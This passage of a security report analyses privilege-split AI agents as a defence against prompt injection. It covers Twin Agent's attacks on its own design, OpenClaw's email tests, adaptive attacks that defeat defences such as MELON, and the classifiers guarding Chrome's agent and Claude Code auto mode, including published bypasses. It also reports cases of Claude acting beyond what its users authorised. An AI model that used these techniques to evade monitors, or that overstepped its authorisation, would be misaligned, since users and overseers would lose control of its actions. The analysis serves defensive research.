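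Typed values caused no measurable loss of performance in two simpler cases. A shopping agent received two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. It completed 22.4 per cent of its tasks, compared with 21.8 per cent for an ordinary agent. A calendar agent received the other person's proposed meeting times as choices from a fixed set of slots. It succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 90 per cent for an ordinary agent. Attacks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time against the ordinary shopping agent and 63 per cent against the ordinary calendar agent, but never against the split agents.

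A value of the right type can still be false, like the $40 on the lamp's fake price label, and a range check like those in RLBox's validators would not detect the lie. Jacob and colleagues exclude deception from the attacks they try to stop. Their example is an attacker who misleads a share-trading agent by flooding social media with negative posts. Their bug-fixing agent has a similar weakness. A dishonest report could point the privileged model at code that works correctly, or make the judge choose the worst of the three plans. The test would not have counted either result as a successful attack, because it checked only whether the agent created an unwanted file.

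The shopping agent limits this kind of deception by using the median score, so one dishonest review has little effect on a product with many reviews. But its privileged model reads the rest of the product page directly, including the description. The design treats that text as trusted, although on a real marketplace the seller may have written it.

### Hints of a hundred characters

Developers who use typed values must work out a suitable set for each task. Twin Agent avoids this by letting the quarantined model send short hints in ordinary language. For a software repair, each step runs as follows:

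1. The quarantined model reads the bug report and the record of what the privileged model has done so far.
2. It may write a hint of up to 100 characters about what to do next.
3. A detector, which is another language model, blocks the hint if it looks like an attack.
4. The privileged model reads the hint, along with a standing reminder that hints are untrusted, and runs one command.
5. Both models see the command's output.

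The quarantined model can keep its hints short because it knows what the privileged model already knows and has to supply only the missing piece. The table compares the results with those of other agents under fixed attacks:

| Benchmark and model | Agent | Utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Strict split | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
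| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ordinary | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |
| Customer records and finance, GPT-5.2 | Ordinary | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 95.0% | 3.3% |

On software repair, Twin Agent cost about twice as much per bug as the ordinary agent. On AgentDojo, its hints could be up to 200 characters long. The CaMeL figure on AgentDojo comes from a rerun in which the researchers lowered CaMeL's limit on retrying a failed plan from ten to three to save computing. They put CaMeL's original result at about 35 per cent, so the lower limit explains only a small part of the gap. Twin Agent's AgentDojo average doesn't show that utility on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5 to 66.7 per cent.

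A 100-character hint can carry far more information than typed values. Two scores from 0 to 10 have 121 possible combinations, or just under 7 bits, while 100 characters drawn from the 95 on a standard keyboard can hold up to 657 bits. "Delete setup.py, then rerun the tests." takes only 38 characters, so the limit doesn't keep instructions out, but it does remove the room to justify them. The design assumes that an attacker needs a long text to persuade a recent model to do something harmful, and that no short text can both persuade the model and get past the detector. In tests with limits between 50 and 200 characters, longer hints raised both utility and the success of attacks.

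### Attacking Twin Agent on purpose

The researchers then attacked their own design in two stages. They first had a language model write malicious hints and revise them for up to 100 rounds, based on how the detector and the privileged model responded. This produced 20 hints, ten meant to get a file deleted and ten meant to get a secret code written to a file. They then added text to each bug report telling the quarantined model to copy one of the hints word for word.

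The quarantined model obeyed every time in a separate test of this step. In the full test, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 runs, and the privileged model carried out the harmful action in 11 of those 57.

The attacker had captured the exposed model from the start, so the result estimates P(R | E), the chance that the rest falls once the exposed part has fallen:

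P(R | E) ≈ 57/232 × 11/57 = 0.246 × 0.193 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 per cent.

This is the figure to compare with ordinary software. An attack success rate from a fixed test combines how easily the exposed model is compromised with what happens afterwards. The 0 per cent in the table could mean that the split held, or only that the quarantined model ignored the planted text and sent nothing harmful. Engineers who test a software sandbox don't give it credit for attacks that never reached it. Mozilla's search for sandbox escapes and the helicopter exercise both started with the exposed part already compromised.

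The 4.7 per cent is an average over hints picked at random from the 20, but a real attacker would use the best one. The researchers also refined the hints against a single step of the agent's work, because using whole runs would have cost too much. Sampling error alone means the true average could be anywhere from roughly 3 to 8 per cent.

The researchers reran the 11 failures five times each, and none of the 55 reruns ended in the harmful action. They conclude that the failures were random and that nothing about those 11 bug reports made them reliably exploitable. But 55 clean runs are too few to rule out the original failure rate. If every run had a 4.7 per cent chance of failure, all 55 would be clean about 7 per cent of the time, and at 5.3 per cent they would all be clean about 5 per cent of the time.

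Random failures also favour an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.047)ⁿ, which passes one half at 15 attempts, and anyone can file 15 bug reports. The OpenSSH race condition of 2024 took about 10,000 tries to exploit and was still a serious flaw, but it came from faulty code that could be corrected, and this weakness does not. *Twin Agent* accepts that any success is a security failure and suggests a better detector, or a vote among several runs, which would add to the cost.

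### 649 emails in OpenClaw

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tried to measure how much of the protection comes from the split itself. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents. They took 22,899 malicious emails from an earlier Microsoft contest, each meant to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message, and ran them against a single agent using GPT-5 mini. It fell for 649, or 2.83 per cent. They then tried those 649 on three other designs:

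| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured messages alone | 92 of 649 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 of 649 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 of 649 | 0% |

With structured messages alone, one agent summarises each email in a form with fields for the sender, subject, contents and action items, but it can still send email. With isolation alone, a reader agent that cannot send email writes a summary for a second agent, which can send email but sees only the summary. A malicious request in an email therefore succeeds against the isolated design only if the reader includes it in the summary and the sender then acts on it.

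Isolation clearly mattered more than the form, but the zero for the combination is weaker evidence than it looks. The form's fields hold free text, so unlike Jacob and colleagues' types, they can contain instructions. The pattern checker found material from the attacks in 63.7 per cent of the summaries, but logged it without blocking it. In those cases the sending agent read some of the attacker's material and did not act on it. Whether an agent acts on such material depends on the model, and Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that better-crafted requests might get through. The difference between two successes and none is also too small to show that the form adds anything to isolation.

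The choice of emails also affects the comparison. A model's answers vary between runs, so some of the 649 emails may have succeeded against the single agent by luck and would often fail on a second try even with no defence. Cheng and Tsao did not test the split designs on the 22,250 emails that failed against the single agent. Their rate of 0.009 per cent for isolation across the whole set assumes that all of those would have failed again.

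### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Another limitation is that the OpenClaw emails were written to attack other systems, and their writers could not adjust them after seeing how this one responded. Most tests of split agents share this limitation.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show how much that can matter. They attacked the 12 defences whose failure Narisetty and colleagues cite as a warning. These defences were meant to stop prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used a program that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the responses and modified the most promising attacks. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers.

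One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against this and a similar defence as little as 1 per cent of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step the model had to complete before it could carry out the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

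Another defence, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON treats the call as the result of planted text. Without using any knowledge of this check, the search found attacks that worked 76 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew about the check could raise the rate to 95 per cent by telling the model to behave normally when summarising.

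Fixed attacks make defences look stronger than they are, partly because developers often build or train a defence on known attacks, and a test on similar ones mostly measures whether the defence has learned them. Real attackers look for whatever the test left out. Automated search can also overstate a defence's strength. On a subset of cases, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

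None of the 12 defences was a privilege split, so their failure rates do not carry over directly to split agents. The finding matters most where a split relies on a model's judgement. Twin Agent relies on its detector and privileged model to resist bad hints, and the OpenClaw design relies on the sending agent to ignore bad summaries. Jacob and colleagues' agents don't rely on a model to recognise instructions in a typed value, though an adaptive attacker could still look for the most damaging false values.

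### Chrome's agent

Google, Anthropic and GitHub each document how they split an agent that customers can use. In all three, the model exposed to untrusted material also chooses which actions to attempt, which CaMeL forbids. A separate component then checks or carries out the model's requests. This is closer to OpenSSH, where the monitor approves or rejects requests from the exposed child process, than to Willison's two-model design.

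*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's version. A planning model reads web pages and proposes each click or entry. Parker calls this model "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection because it reads those pages. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner receives the reason and either tries something else or returns control to the user. Parker credits Willison's pattern and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

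Unlike OpenSSH's monitor, the critic has to judge what the user would want. It also has less information than the planner. A captured planner might propose an action that looks suitable as described but does harm on the actual page, much like the clicks in branch steering.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use for a task. The full design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. A separate check, also isolated from web content, must approve each addition. These limits extend Site Isolation to the agent, which could otherwise carry data between sites where the user is logged in. Ordinary code also restricts any web address the model writes to known public addresses, since private data can be leaked inside an address.

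Google relaxed this part for convenience in the first release, which tracked only the list of sites where the agent may both read and act, while Google learned how often the limits would get in users' way. The agent also asks for confirmation before it visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before it makes purchases or sends messages. Parker gives no attack success rates. Google offers up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's boundaries, compared with up to $250,000 for running code outside Chrome's sandbox. Google Cloud also promotes the agent to businesses as "auto browse".

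### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's data supports Willison's worry about such requests. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of them. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped a clearly dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time, while a classifier stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. The classifier is the core of *auto mode*, which became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

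Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier much like Chrome's checker. The main model reads files, web pages and command output, while the classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the main model proposes. Anthropic withholds what the main model reads because it may contain planted text, and the main model's explanations because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier therefore cannot check, for example, whether the main model found a job number in a reliable record or made it up.

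Claude Code lets some actions skip the classifier. It allows reading and searching files because neither can change anything, and it allows edits inside the project folder so that routine coding does not have to wait for a check. A captured agent could therefore put a flaw in the project's code, and the user would have to notice it when reviewing the changes.

Anthropic also accepted more missed dangers in return for fewer interruptions. A fast first check blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, which would make the tool tiresome to use. A slower second check now reconsiders whatever the first one blocks, with these results:

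| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data thefts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 per cent is based on only 52 actions, in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised and no attacker was involved. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user.

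Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had outside companies attack it, and the results depended heavily on the method. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the testers had refined these attacks against an older model, and only 0.09 per cent succeeded against the new models even with auto mode off, so the result is little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works. Apollo Research, a safety company, instead inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12 per cent. After Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7 per cent, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Apollo's figure is more comparable to Twin Agent's 4.7 per cent, because it measures the classifier without first requiring an attacker to fool the main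 model.

Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that bypassed it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that it worked in three of five runs, and that two versions of a second attack worked in three and four of five. Rehberger cautioned that these samples were small. As with Chrome's −2 handle, each step looked reasonable on its own, but together they led Claude Code to run the attacker's program. The attack was not among Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios, so it does not contradict their result.

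Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, adds that in a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked its command. Willison later accepted a reader's correction that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed the attacker's instructions. It misjudged what an ordinary-looking command would do in a folder the attacker had prepared. Keeping planted text away from the checker does not prevent this mistake. Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended coding agents should run in an operating system sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys within reach.

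AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a separate attack that used planted text to run code through both auto mode and the similar "auto-review" mode of OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### GitHub's separate jobs

GitHub enforces its split with ordinary permissions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in one of its automated jobs normally has the same access, so a hijacked agent could read login secrets and contact any server. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent runs in a job that can read the code repository but not change it. The agent writes requests to a file, such as a comment to post or a code change to propose. After it finishes, separate jobs with the necessary permissions carry out the requests that the workflow's settings allow. GitHub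 says that even a fully compromised agent therefore cannot change the repository directly. GitHub's draft *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (October 2026) describes the aim as "strict privilege separation".

The requests can still be harmful. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job checks them for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before they are carried out. The workflow's owner decides how much to automate after that, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge code changes without a person's review. In such a workflow, if a captured agent gets a malicious change past the detection job and the owner's rules, a job with the permission the agent lacks could merge it.
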